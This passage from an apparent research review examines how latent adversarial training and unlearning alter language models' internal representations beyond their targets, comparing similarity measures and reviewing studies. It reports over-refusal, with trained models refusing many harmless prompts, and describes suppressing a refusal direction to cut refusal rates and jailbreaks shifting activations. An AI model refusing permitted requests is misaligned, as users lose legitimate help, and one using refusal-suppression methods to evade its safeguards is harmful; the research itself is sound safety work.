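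The KL penalty also weights each token by its original probability, so raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.0003 adds only about 0.0001 to the penalty. Dang and colleagues also tested the squared difference between log probabilities, which counts rare tokens as heavily as common ones. This constrains more of the output, but activations can still change if later layers compensate.

Activation matching prevents such compensation at the layer where it is applied. Earlier layers may still change, as long as the activations at the matched layer meet their targets. RMU freezes the later layers. If training also updated weights after the matched layer, as LAT with adapters throughout the network does, those later layers could change freely unless another loss term constrained them.

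If training leaves a linear layer's outputs unchanged on the retained inputs, then ΔW r = 0 for every retained input r, where ΔW is the change in the layer's weights. The output then also stays the same for any weighted sum of retained inputs, but it can change for an input with a component outside their span (the set of all such sums).

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove a version of this for logistic regression, a one-layer classifier. Their model trains on random labels for the examples it should forget and on correct labels for the rest. In the long run, with vanishing weight decay, its predictions on the retained training examples match those of a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten ones. But if a new input is partly a combination of retained examples and partly a combination of forgotten ones, the second part still causes an error.

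Their proof assumes at least as many dimensions as training examples. But a single layer of a language model may have only 4,096 dimensions, while the retained text supplies far more token vectors than that. These vectors probably span the whole space, so a perfect match would rule out any change to that layer. Training therefore has to compromise between the retention term and the rest of the loss. The retention term will constrain the layer most along directions that the retained text uses heavily, and least along those it rarely uses. Retained text from an encyclopedia might therefore do little to protect the model's ability to do long division.

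One remedy is to make the retained data cover a wider region of activation space. Dang and colleagues do this by adding small random noise to the activations of harmless text during training. They describe unlearning as accidentally planting a backdoor, because the model learns to link terms from the hazardous texts with a disrupted representation. The noise makes the model less sensitive to such terms when they appear in harmless questions. They report that this substantially improved the answers to these questions while preserving the unlearning and performance on ordinary retained text.

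KL penalties and activation matching also have no effect on the first training update, because the trained model and the original start out identical and both penalties are at their minimum, where the gradient is zero. That update comes entirely from the harmful prompts, and the penalties begin to counteract changes only after some have occurred. Interleaved fine-tuning on harmless conversations affects training from the first step, but it may itself change representations outside the targeted behaviour.

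### What the adversary adds to ordinary fine-tuning

Everything so far would also apply to a matched control trained without an adversary. The adversary changes both the gradient g and the input t in the one-layer formula.

The adversarial perturbation makes the gradient from harmful prompts larger. The part of the loss that raises the probability p of a refusal token has a gradient of size 1 − p with respect to that token's score. A perturbation that lowers p from 0.95 to 0.2 therefore increases this gradient sixteenfold, from 0.05 to 0.8. Optimisers such as Adam largely cancel a uniform increase in gradient size, so the weights need not move sixteen times as far. But they do not cancel a change in the balance between losses, so the larger gradient from harmful prompts gives the retention term relatively less influence.

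The adversary also changes which inputs overlap with the training data. For the layer just after a perturbation, the input is t + δ, so an unrelated input moves by

```
Δz(u) = −η · g (t · u + δ · u)
```

Suppose that the overlap t · u is 0.1 and the perturbation δ has length 0.3. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random δ typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with u, so it changes the overlap by only about 0.005. An adversarial δ with a cosine of 0.5 would raise the overlap to 0.25. The adversary searches for directions that strongly affect the later layers, probably because the model also uses those directions for other text. This is a reason to expect training with adversarial perturbations to change other representations more than training with random ones of the same size, although the perturbations vary from prompt to prompt and their effects on the overlap may partly cancel.

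In refusal training, the extra overlap may be between harmful and harmless requests. Yu and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks move activations towards those of harmless requests. If the latent adversary's perturbations do the same, LAT trains the model to refuse when its activations resemble those of a harmless request. The model may then refuse harmless requests as well, which would fit the sharp rise in Qwen3-8B's over-refusal after LAT. The effect would reach inputs similar to the training requests first and might not reach arithmetic.

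### A penalty on every direction

Theoretical work gives a reason to expect effects beyond the targeted behaviour. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) analyse training against perturbed embeddings in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

Their model is one layer of linear attention preceded by a trainable embedding matrix W. Each prompt contains N examples, which are input vectors with numerical labels, and one unlabelled query. Within a prompt, the label is always the same linear function of the input, but the function differs between prompts, so the model has to infer it from the examples. The adversary may move the embedding of each example by up to ε to make the prediction worse.

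The exact adversarial loss is hard to minimise, so Fu and Wang minimise an upper bound on it. The resulting model predicts

```
(1/N) · Y Xᵀ Wᵀ ( W Γ Λ Wᵀ + Tr(Λ) ε² I )⁻¹ W Λ x_q
```

X and Y hold the example inputs and their labels, and x_q is the query. Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which describes how much they vary in each direction, and Tr(Λ) is their total variance. Γ is nearly equal to Λ when the prompt contains many examples.

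The important term is Tr(Λ) ε² I. It adds the same amount in every direction, as ridge regression does. Ridge regression is a standard statistical method that shrinks a model's coefficients to make its predictions less sensitive to noise. To see the effect, hold W at the identity matrix and let N be very large. The model then multiplies the contribution of a direction with variance λ by

```
λ² / ( λ² + Tr(Λ) ε² )
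```

Without an adversary this factor is 1, and the prediction is correct. If two directions have variances 1 and 0.1, and ε² is 0.1, the factors become 0.90 and 0.08. The model uses the first direction slightly less and nearly stops using the second. On average the second direction accounts for a tenth as much of the variation in the label as the first, but ignoring it still makes the predictions less accurate.

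If LAT worked in the same way, its effects would extend beyond directions connected with refusal or hazardous knowledge. The adversary's perturbations are limited in length but not in direction, so training would make the model less sensitive in every direction. Directions in which activations vary little would be affected most, and these might carry information that matters for few prompts.

The effect in LAT is probably weaker and less uniform. In the theory, the adversary attacks every prompt, and there is no separate harmless data. LAT's retention term trains on unperturbed text, which rewards the model for keeping the directions that text requires. The theory also describes a model trained from a special starting point to the optimum, while LAT makes a few hundred updates to an already trained model. Finally, the theory's solution minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, and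 minimising the exact loss might require less shrinkage.

Where the attack is applied also matters. Fu and Wang's adversary perturbs the embeddings of the worked examples, which a linear layer then processes, while LAT perturbs the residual stream at several depths, with many nonlinear layers in between. The proof doesn't cover this case, though the comparison still has some basis because the activations at layer 8 can be treated as the input to the rest of the network.

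Fu and Wang also trained six real language models against embedding perturbations. They measured general answer quality by win rate, which is how often a judge model preferred the answers to those of an older model. The win rate fell for all six, for example from 91% to 77% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 91% to 16% for Mistral-7B. The experiment had no matched control trained without the adversary, so these results do not show that ridge-like shrinkage caused the drop.

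A second experiment in the same paper gives the theory less support than it seems to. The theory suggests that a robust model should have an embedding matrix whose singular values (the factors by which it stretches different directions) are neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang added a penalty on the spread of these values, and Vicuna-7B's win rate after training rose from 37% to 65%. But they also reduced the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could have preserved answer quality by itself. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell from 46% to 30%. Changing the strength of the penalty between 0.2 and 1.0 had little consistent effect on either of the two models they tested. They attribute this to the optimiser's rescaling of gradients.

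### Resisting a fixed bound with larger activations

The ridge formula also suggests that a model could lower its adversarial loss by scaling up its embeddings, without becoming more robust in any useful sense. Suppose the embedding matrix is ten times the identity instead of the identity. The bound ε is then ten times smaller relative to the embeddings, which has the same effect in the formula as dividing ε² by a hundred. In the example above, the two factors rise from 0.90 and 0.08 to 0.999 and 0.90.

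This would not help against attacks on the actual input, because a larger embedding matrix magnifies changes to the input too. Fu and Wang's limit on the error under such attacks reflects this. If all the singular values equal s, the part of the limit that depends on s and ε is proportional to

```
s⁴ / ( s⁴ + ε⁴ )
```

For a fixed ε, this rises as s grows, so larger embeddings give a weaker guarantee. (It is an upper limit, so the actual error need not rise.)

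A transformer can similarly weaken a perturbation by enlarging its activations. In Llama models, each attention and MLP block rescales the residual stream to a standard length before using it. If the whole stream became twice as long, these blocks would receive the same values as before, but a perturbation of length 6 would have only half its former effect. This would change the raw activations for every input, including arithmetic and French. A KL penalty would not discourage the change, but activation matching would, at least at the layer where it is applied.

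LAT may lengthen a model's activations, which would make a perturbation of fixed size relatively smaller, but this is a conjecture. Training with a low-rank adapter may make such growth difficult. Doubling the length of the residual stream would require doubling what nearly every layer writes to it, and a low-rank adapter can't double a full weight matrix because it can change the matrix in only a few directions. The growth is more plausible when training updates all the weights. Comparing activation lengths in the original model, the matched control and the LAT model could test the conjecture. Setting the perturbation bound as a fraction of the current activation length would remove the advantage of longer activations.

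### Evidence on overlap from unlearning

The most direct tests of whether overlap causes collateral damage come from unlearning without LAT. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the overlap by training six 254-million-parameter language models on the same English Wikipedia data while separating biology from other subjects to different degrees.

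To do this, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology. During a special part of training, biology articles updated only these reserved parts, and the model processed a tenth of the other articles with them switched off. This special training took up the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the steps. By three measures of the distance between groups of final-layer activations, more special training separated biology further from the rest, with the largest change between 40 and 60%.

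The researchers then used three methods to remove biology knowledge from each model and compared the damage to other subjects at the same level of forgetting. Under RMU and a form of gradient ascent, the damage was about four times lower in the most separated models than in the ordinary model. Under the third method, it was only 1.3 times lower, and the standard errors overlapped.

The weak result fits the overlap account quite well. The third method trains on the retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values in any direction. It never uses the biology text, so its updates do not depend on how much biology overlaps with anything else. However, the pattern under RMU was not perfectly regular, since the model with 20% special training did about as well as the most separated ones. The damage under RMU was also very small in every model, so the fourfold difference is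 between two small numbers.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed other properties of the models. An obvious candidate is where the knowledge is stored, because the procedure was designed to concentrate a subject in a few parameters. That concentration may also have made the models with less overlap easier to edit. They measured damage by the rise in prediction loss, not by how far activations moved.

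Overlap should also determine which inputs the model gets worse on. In linear regression, Dolgova and Stich prove that using gradient ascent to forget one example raises the expected squared error on a retained example roughly in proportion to the square of the inner product of the two inputs. For unit-length inputs, a cosine of 0.1 would therefore add about one hundredth as much error as a cosine of 1. When there are several examples to forget, the added error depends on the part of the retained input that lies in the span of the forgotten inputs.

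They tested the idea on image classifiers, comparing the results with a model retrained without the forgotten images. In one experiment they removed half of the couch training images from a 100-category classifier. After gradient ascent, accuracy was 69.6% on all test images, compared with 72.1% for the retrained model, and 31.0% on couch test images, compared with 49.6%. A modest average loss can therefore hide a large loss close to the target. But damage near the target does not always extend to new examples. Random labelling lowered accuracy on the retained couch training images by 11 points, yet accuracy on couch test images was 50.2%, about the same as the retrained model's.

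Dolgova and Stich attribute much of the damage to a mismatch between the outputs that unlearning imposes and those that a retrained model would give. The unlearning results are therefore probably a better guide to LAT when it removes knowledge than when it strengthens refusal. A chat model already refuses most harmful requests, so without a perturbation, LAT mostly trains it to give responses it already gives. Unlearning with random labels or scrambled representations requires much larger changes.

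For language models, the evidence on proximity is less detailed. Dahal and colleagues sorted retained facts by how similar their representations were to those of the removed facts. After unlearning, the model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.85 in the least similar quarter (mean cosine 0.48) and 0.75 in the most similar quarter (mean cosine 0.61). They interpret this as evidence that drift increases with proximity. But they measured answers, not activations, and they report no starting probabilities for each quarter, so the most similar facts may have been harder before unlearning. The probability also may not fall steadily as similarity rises. If these figures come from the same run as their method's reported overall average of 0.852, the two middle quarters must average about 0.90, which is higher than the least similar quarter.

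Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, compared answers before and after unlearning and found that answers to retained questions changed more when the questions were closer to the forgotten material in representation space. Giving nearby questions more weight in the retention data raised Llama-3-8B's score on questions neighbouring the forgotten material from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while the amount forgotten hardly changed. At least part of the damage near the target could therefore be avoided by changing the retention data.

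Xu and colleagues also tracked the distances between retained questions and the forgotten material during training. The distances changed by only 1.1% on average, and their ranking stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.998. The representations could still have moved far from where they started, because if two inputs overlap strongly, an update moves them in nearly the same direction and can leave the distance between them unchanged.

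## How to compare a trained model's representations with the original's

The distances that Xu and colleagues tracked stay the same if every question's representation moves by the same amount in the same direction. Other measures miss other kinds of change.

For all the comparisons below, researchers first feed the same n texts to the original model and the trained one, and record the activations at one layer and one token position, often the last. This gives two matrices, X for the original model and Y for the trained one, each with n rows (one per text) and d columns (4,096 for Llama-2-7B). A similarity measure reduces the two matrices to one number or a few, so it necessarily ignores some differences between them. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists six kinds of transformation that a measure may ignore, including reordering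 the neurons, rotating the activations, rescaling them all by one factor and adding the same vector to each. Which of these should count as a difference depends on the purpose of the comparison.

Researchers often use these measures on networks trained separately, where neuron 17 in one network doesn't correspond to neuron 17 in the other. But a LAT model starts as an exact copy of the original. Its coordinates still largely match the original's after a few hundred updates, and low-rank adapters could hardly rotate 4,096 dimensions at once. So it makes sense to compare coordinates directly, and a measure that ignores rotation may miss a real change.

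### Five measures

Cosine similarity compares the two activations of each text:

```
cos_i = (x_i · y_i) / ( ‖x_i‖ ‖y_i‖ )
```

Cosine similarity between the two models' activations gives a separate value for each text, so it can show which texts moved. Even a value close to 1 can hide a noticeable change. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of 8 degrees, which moves the end of a vector by 14% of its length. Cosine ignores length, so it would not detect that a model had enlarged all its activations to weaken a bounded perturbation. It also stays high if all activations share a large common component, even when the part that distinguishes one text from another has changed. Subtracting each model's mean activation first (centring) removes that component, and *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* uses this version.

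Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares relations among texts. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. After centring the columns of X and Y, it is

```
CKA(X, Y) = ‖Yᵀ X‖_F²  /  ( ‖Xᵀ X‖_F · ‖Yᵀ Y‖_F )
```

where the subscript F denotes the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The same number comes from taking the dot product of every pair of texts in each model, arranging these in two n × n tables, and computing the cosine between the tables. CKA ignores rotation, uniform rescaling and any constant shift.

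The orthogonal Procrustes distance looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings X as close as possible to Y, and measures what is left over:

```
d(X, Y) = min over Q  ‖X Q − Y‖_F = √( 2 − 2 ‖Xᵀ Y‖_* )
```

The second form assumes that both matrices have been centred and scaled to length 1, and the star denotes the sum of the singular values. The distance then runs from 0 to about 1.41. It ignores the same three things as CKA. Computing the distance again without Q shows how much of the change was only a rotation.

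Nearest-neighbour overlap asks which texts lie close together. If N_i(X) is the set of k texts nearest to text i in the original model, the overlap is

```
(1/n) Σ_i  |N_i(X) ∩ N_i(Y)|  /  |N_i(X) ∪ N_i(Y)|
```

With k = 10, a text that has eight nearest neighbours in common between the two models scores 8/12, or 0.67, because the two sets contain 12 distinct neighbours. This measure does not detect changes that leave the neighbours the same, such as two groups of texts moving further apart.

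Principal angles compare directions. The principal components of X are the perpendicular directions in which its activations vary most, in descending order. Put the first k of them in the columns of a matrix V_X, do the same for Y, and compute

```
cos θ_i = i-th singular value of  V_Xᵀ V_Y
```

If all k angles are zero, the two models' representations vary within the same k-dimensional space. The angles treat each direction equally, whatever its variance, and don't depend on how the texts are arranged within the space. They can depend heavily on k. If components k and k + 1 have nearly equal variance, a tiny change in the representations can swap them and produce an angle of 90 degrees.

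Canonical correlation analysis compares two models by the angles between their activation patterns across texts, not between directions in activation space, so applying an invertible linear transformation to either model's activations doesn't change the result. Kornblith and colleagues prove that when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are texts, any measure with this property gives the same result for all full-rank representations, which makes it useless for comparing them. Llama-2-7B's layers have 4,096 dimensions, so the comparison would need well over 4,096 texts.

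Constant shifts are particularly important to check for in refusal training. If LAT moved the activations for every harmless request the same distance along Yu and colleagues' harmfulness direction, the model might refuse many more of those requests, but CKA would remain 1, the Procrustes distance would remain 0 and centred cosine would not change. A comparison should therefore also report the difference between the two models' mean activations and the ratio of their typical activation lengths.

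### Two worked examples

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and four texts have the activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Training rotates them all by 90 degrees, to (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Every text's new activation is perpendicular to its old one, so every cosine is 0. But the dot product between any two texts is the same as before. The numerator of CKA is 68, and so is the denominator:

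```
CKA = 68 / ( √68 · √68 ) = 1
```

In the second example, the activations vary independently in two directions, with variances of 100 and 1, and training deletes the second direction. Up to a common factor that cancels, XᵀX has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, while YᵀY and YᵀX have 100 and 0. Then

```
CKA = 100² / ( √(100² + 1²) · 100 ) = 0.99995
```

If the second direction distinguished French from English, this layer no longer represents that difference, even though CKA has fallen by only 0.00005. High CKA therefore doesn't guarantee that a layer still represents a particular concept.

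| Measure | All activations rotated | Smaller direction deleted | Question about collateral change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0 | 0.995 for a typical text | Which texts moved, and by how much? |
| CKA | 1 | 0.99995 | Are the main similarities among texts still the same? |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | 0.10 | How much changed apart from a rotation? |
| Neighbour overlap | 1 | about 0.2 | Does each text still resemble the same other texts? |
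| Principal angles | 90° for the main direction | 90° for the second direction | Do activations still vary in the same directions? |

The overlap of 0.2 is for a text near the middle of 1,000 normally distributed texts, with k = 10. In a real layer with thousands of directions, deleting one small direction would change the neighbours much less. The last 90° assumes that another, perpendicular direction has become the second largest.

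CKA misses the deletion because it weights each direction by the square of its variance. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived this for a single principal component replaced by noise, and showed that a measure closely related to the Procrustes distance depends on the variance itself. They also adjusted random numbers to score highly for similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. CKA could come close to 1 while the adjusted numbers still held less information about the monkeys' task than the recordings did. On the dataset they examined, a high Procrustes similarity guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse.

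Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same weakness when they tested similarity measures on BERT, an early language model. They deleted principal components from its last layer, smallest first, until the distance from the intact layer exceeded the distance between two BERT models pretrained from different random seeds. CKA reached that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, a classifier reading a sentence's sentiment from the layer had dropped from 80% accuracy to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The Procrustes distance reached its threshold after they had deleted about 85%, when accuracy was already down to 70%. A small distance on either measure therefore doesn't show that a particular concept is intact.

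### How reliable CKA is in language models

CKA can also give unrelated representations a high score when there are few texts and many dimensions. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed it for two unrelated sets of random numbers with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, and got 0.976. For random data with n samples and d dimensions, the expected score is roughly d/(n + d), so even 1,000 samples in 4,096 dimensions would give about 0.80. CKA compares two tables of dot products between samples, one for each set. Each sample's dot product with itself is much larger than its dot products with the others, so both tables have large values on the diagonal, which raises the score. Debiased CKA leaves the diagonal out and gave 0.001 for the same data.

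The bias is smaller for real activations, which vary mainly in far fewer directions. When Tang and colleagues compared models from different families on 200 questions, the correction lowered the average score from 0.718 to 0.646.

Even the corrected score stays well above zero for unrelated language models. In a comparison of seven pretrained models from separate training runs, every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, and versions with random weights averaged 0.46. One base model, Qwen3-1.7B, was slightly more similar to the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674). A score of 0.7 between a LAT model and its original would therefore be no evidence that much of the original's representations had survived.

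A few very large activation dimensions make the comparison harder. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models with such large values in the middle layers, one or two principal components account for 50 to 90% of the variance there. Activations in Llama-3-8B reached only 30 to 40, in the final layers, and explaining its variance took hundreds of components.

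To see what this does to CKA, suppose one component has 90% of the variance and a hundred others share the rest equally, with 0.1% each. If training replaced all hundred with unrelated noise, CKA would be about

```
0.9² / ( 0.9² + 100 × 0.001² ) = 0.9999
```

CKA can also overstate a change. When *Geometric Stability* (2026) removed only the leading component from synthetic data, CKA fell from 1.0 to 0.27. A low score could therefore reflect a change in one dominant direction while everything else stayed the same. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* calls a low CKA "definitive evidence" of a fundamental change in the relations among texts, which seems too strong.

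Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, reduce the problem by removing the five highest-variance dimensions before computing CKA, though CKA still weights the remaining dimensions by the square of their variance. For LAT, it would be sensible to report the score with and without those five dimensions, since a large difference would show that a few dimensions determine the result.

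CKA also responds weakly to small changes. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives an upper bound on the fall in CKA that is roughly proportional to the square of the size of the change. Halving the change reduces the bound to about a quarter, so the representations of a LAT model with a CKA of 0.99 may have changed by much more than 1%.

A low CKA score does not prove that a model behaves differently. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models that were trained to have low CKA with one another but produced very similar outputs. Such a difference in representations would still be a collateral change as defined here, but it could not explain a capability loss.

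### Shared invariances

All five measures use the activations produced by a chosen set of texts. They don't test which differences between inputs a model is insensitive to, and LAT is designed to make a model insensitive to the differences produced by the adversary's perturbations.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, developed STIR, a test of whether two image classifiers share invariances. They start with an image of random pixels and adjust it until a reference network represents it almost identically to a chosen image. They then give both images to a second network. If it also represents them alike, both networks are invariant to the differences between the images. The STIR score is the CKA between the second network's representations of the original images and its representations of the adjusted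 ones.

They applied it to pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights:

| Training of both networks | CKA | STIR, in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 |
| Adversarial | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 |

The ordinary pair had the higher CKA score, although its networks shared far fewer invariances. The adversarial pair had high STIR scores, but its two networks did not agree on all images. When Nanda and colleagues searched for images that one network represented alike and the other represented as differently as possible, the STIR score fell below 0.1 for both pairs.

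A LAT model could match its original on a thousand ordinary texts but ignore distinctions that don't arise in those texts. The ridge-like shrinkage in Fu and Wang's theory would be an example. Adapting STIR to text would take some work, because gradient descent can adjust pixels gradually but not words. One could instead look for changes to early-layer activations that barely affect the original model's later layers, then apply the same changes to the LAT model. The test should also be run in the other direction, since one model may ignore everything the other ignores and more.

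### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison for LAT should score target, near and far inputs separately. Pooling them would make an intended change in how the model represents harmful requests look like collateral change. Pooling can also hide damage. The direction that separates harmful requests from everything else may have by far the largest variance, and CKA could then stay near 1 even if the representations of the arithmetic problems had been scrambled among themselves. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) also splits its inputs, scoring parts of an artificial grammar separately, and *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) does the same for easy and hard problems. The target, near and far groups should contain equal numbers of texts, because the bias in ordinary CKA depends on the number of texts.

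The far group should include several kinds of text, each scored separately. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared image classifiers trained to different degrees of adversarial robustness. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the more robust models had more similar representations by all four measures used. For models trained and tested on two smaller datasets, only neighbour overlap was still significantly related to robustness. Similarly, finding little change in a language model's representations of encyclopedia articles might not mean there is little change for long division.

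Both models must process exactly the same text in the same format. If each generated its own reply first, their activations would differ because the words differed, and a change in wording would look like a change in representation.

The comparison should cover every layer. A KL penalty constrains the last layers most, so comparing only the final layer could miss changes in the middle of the network. Comparing only the layers that the adversary perturbed would miss changes that began elsewhere. A change at one layer may also disappear within the next few, so comparing every layer helps show whether the change could have affected the output.

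Both models should be measured without the adversary's perturbations. With them in place, the comparison would measure how far they push the activations at that moment, and would greatly overstate the lasting change in the weights. If the LAT model had learned to resist the perturbations and the original had not, the result would instead mix that immediate push with the lasting change.

A matched control, fine-tuned in the same way but without the adversary, keeps researchers from attributing the effects of ordinary fine-tuning to the adversary. Researchers also need to compare the control directly with the LAT model, because the two models' representations can be equally far from the original's but in different directions.

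Training both the LAT model and the control with a second seed shows how much two runs of the same recipe differ, which helps avoid attributing chance variation to LAT. Ding and colleagues used the distance between separately pretrained models as their threshold, but that would be much too lenient here, as nearly any lightly fine-tuned model would fall below it. The right standard is the distance between two runs that start from the same original model and differ in data order, the adapters' initial values and the starting points of the adversary's search. Two runs give only one such distance, so more would be better.

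Finally, a model trained under random latent perturbations, as in Casper and colleagues' experiments, helps separate changes caused by the adversary's search from changes that any noise would cause. The random perturbations should match the adversarial ones in norm, layer and token position. Chan and colleagues used a similar control for attacks on text, putting a random word fragment in each place where their attack had replaced one. In GPT-2, the attack's replacements disrupted the representations more than the random ones did.

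In thousands of dimensions, though, a random perturbation with the same norm as the adversary's usually raises the loss very little, so the model trained with it may end up close to the matched control. If the LAT model differed from both, the cause could be either the directions the adversary found or the higher loss. A further run, with random perturbations enlarged until they raised the loss as much as the adversary's, would help to distinguish these two causes.

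## What has been measured inside trained models

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared activations in a LAT model with those in the model it was trained from, but only on harmful and harmless requests. Further evidence comes from models given related training: fine-tuning on noisy data, unlearning, or adversarial training on images.

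### How LAT changed the representation of refusal

Abbas and colleagues studied three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one fine-tuned against perturbations of the embeddings, and one fine-tuned with untargeted LAT at layer 4. They trained both fine-tuned versions with Casper and colleagues' published code. The embedding version is a partial control because it was also fine-tuned against an adversary, but not one acting on the deeper layers.

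They put together 100 pairs of prompts. Each pair combined a harmful request, such as one for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, with an unrelated harmless one, such as a request for three tips for staying healthy. For each pair they subtracted the harmless prompt's activation at the last token from the harmful prompt's. A singular value decomposition then found the perpendicular directions that account for most of these 100 differences. If σ_k is the k-th singular value, that component's share of the total is

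```
share_k = σ_k² / Σ_j σ_j²
```

| Version of Llama-2-7B-chat | First component | Second component | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 45.8% |
| Embedding perturbations | 43.8% | 4.8% | 51.4% |
| LAT at layer 4 | about 54% | about 20% | about 26% |

The differences became more concentrated after LAT, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal over more directions. The embedding version stayed close to the original, so extra fine-tuning alone probably doesn't explain the change. But they trained only one model of each kind.

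These figures describe what separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so they reveal little about LAT's effect on unrelated text. Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's removes whatever they have in common, so if LAT had moved every prompt's activations by the same vector, all 100 differences would have stayed the same. The figures are also shares, so they don't show whether any component changed in absolute size. If the first component kept its size, the second grew nearly fourfold and all the others together shrank by about half. That would fit the shrinkage of minor directions in Fu and Wang's theory, but the first component may well have changed too.

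The second component may not describe refusal, because the two prompts in a pair also differ in topic, length and wording. Unless the researchers subtracted the average difference beforehand, the first component will lie close to that average, which is what harmful prompts have in common and harmless ones lack. The remaining components then mostly describe variation among the harmful prompts and among the harmless ones. The second component accounts for 9% of this remaining variation in the original model and about 43% in the LAT model. So LAT may have made prompts of every kind vary more along one direction, which would be a collateral change.

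Abbas and colleagues interpret the result as a two-dimensional encoding of refusal, though they acknowledge they don't know exactly what the directions mean. One could test this interpretation by measuring how much the harmless prompts alone vary along the second direction, which would need only the activations they have already recorded.

The same study also measured how often each model refused 520 harmful requests when the direction associated with refusal was suppressed in its activations. Suppressing the LAT model's direction in the original model lowered the refusal rate to 10.8%, compared with 20.4% for the original's own direction. The LAT model's direction would hardly work in the original if LAT had thoroughly rearranged the activations, so this is modest evidence that the two models still use much the same coordinates in the middle of the network, at least for refusal. Suppression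 was most effective at layer 14 in all three versions of the model, so LAT doesn't seem to have moved refusal to a different depth.

### Invalid answers after interventions at early layers

The LAT model gave unusually many invalid answers when Abbas and colleagues intervened at layers 2 to 4, which hints at a wider change. They told a reader who asked about this that 100% of the answers at layers 2 and 3 were invalid. They thought that perturbing layer 4 during training might explain the result at that layer, but they had no clear explanation for layers 2 and 3.

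Training against a perturbation at layer 4 can also change the weights of earlier layers. Those layers could learn to write a signal strong enough to survive the perturbation. If later layers came to depend on that signal, removing part of it at layer 2 or 3 could leave them without a usable signal. This would be a real internal change, and it would probably also affect how the model processes harmless text.

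Alternatively, the intervention may have removed something other than refusal. In the LAT model, harmful and harmless prompts were hard to tell apart in early layers, so the average difference between them there may have been small and reflected incidental features of the prompts. The intervention uses the direction of that difference and ignores its size. If that direction overlapped with one the model needs for all text, suppressing it would break the output even if LAT had barely changed the early layers.

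The early layers might also have become fragile in general. Training against perturbations could make a model rely on fewer directions, so losing any one of them does more damage. Or this training run may have gone badly.

Further interventions would help separate these explanations. If suppressing random directions at layers 2 and 3 also broke the LAT model but not the original, that would suggest the LAT model's early layers are fragile. If the LAT model broke only when its own direction was suppressed, the next step would be to suppress that direction in the original model. If the original broke too, the model had probably always needed that direction. The 520 test requests were all harmful, so the test should also include arithmetic and other inputs far from the behaviour LAT targets.

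Until someone runs these tests, the invalid answers are weak evidence that LAT changes representations outside the behaviour it targets. They show how the LAT model responds when its activations are disturbed in an unusual way, but the model might still represent ordinary text as it did before LAT.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The representations most likely to move are those of harmless prompts that resemble harmful requests. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) examined models' behaviour and activations on these prompts in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*. Their method is called LATPC.

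LATPC computes its perturbation from example prompts, whereas standard LAT searches for the most damaging one. It takes the average difference between the activations of 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, keeps the 30% of dimensions in which this difference is most consistent from pair to pair, and subtracts 0.6 times the result from the activations of each harmful prompt. Training then teaches the model to refuse these prompts anyway. The retention term is ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations.

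Because this training makes models refuse too much, Yi and colleagues add a correction when the model is in use. At each layer, a linear classifier estimates whether a prompt looks harmful but is harmless. If the classifier puts the prompt in that category, the correction moves the activation by the smallest amount that makes the classifier label it plainly harmless.

They tested over-refusal on 130 harmless prompts that look harmful. For Llama-3-8B, the results were:

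| Training | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 10.0% | 62.6% |
| Plain refusal training | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Untargeted LAT | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| Targeted LAT | 44.6% | 62.2% |
| LATPC without the correction | 52.3% | 63.2% |
| LATPC with the correction | 26.2% or 36.2% | 63.1% |

The paper gives two figures for the last row. The higher one is probably the right one for comparing results with and without the correction, because it matches the reported reduction of 16.1 points.

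The rise in over-refusal under targeted LAT is far larger than the sampling error, about four points for 130 prompts. Plain refusal training raised it by much less, so the adversary probably caused most of the increase. As with Qwen3-8B, over-refusal rose sharply while benchmark scores barely changed. These figures also come from researchers who used LAT as a baseline for their own method.

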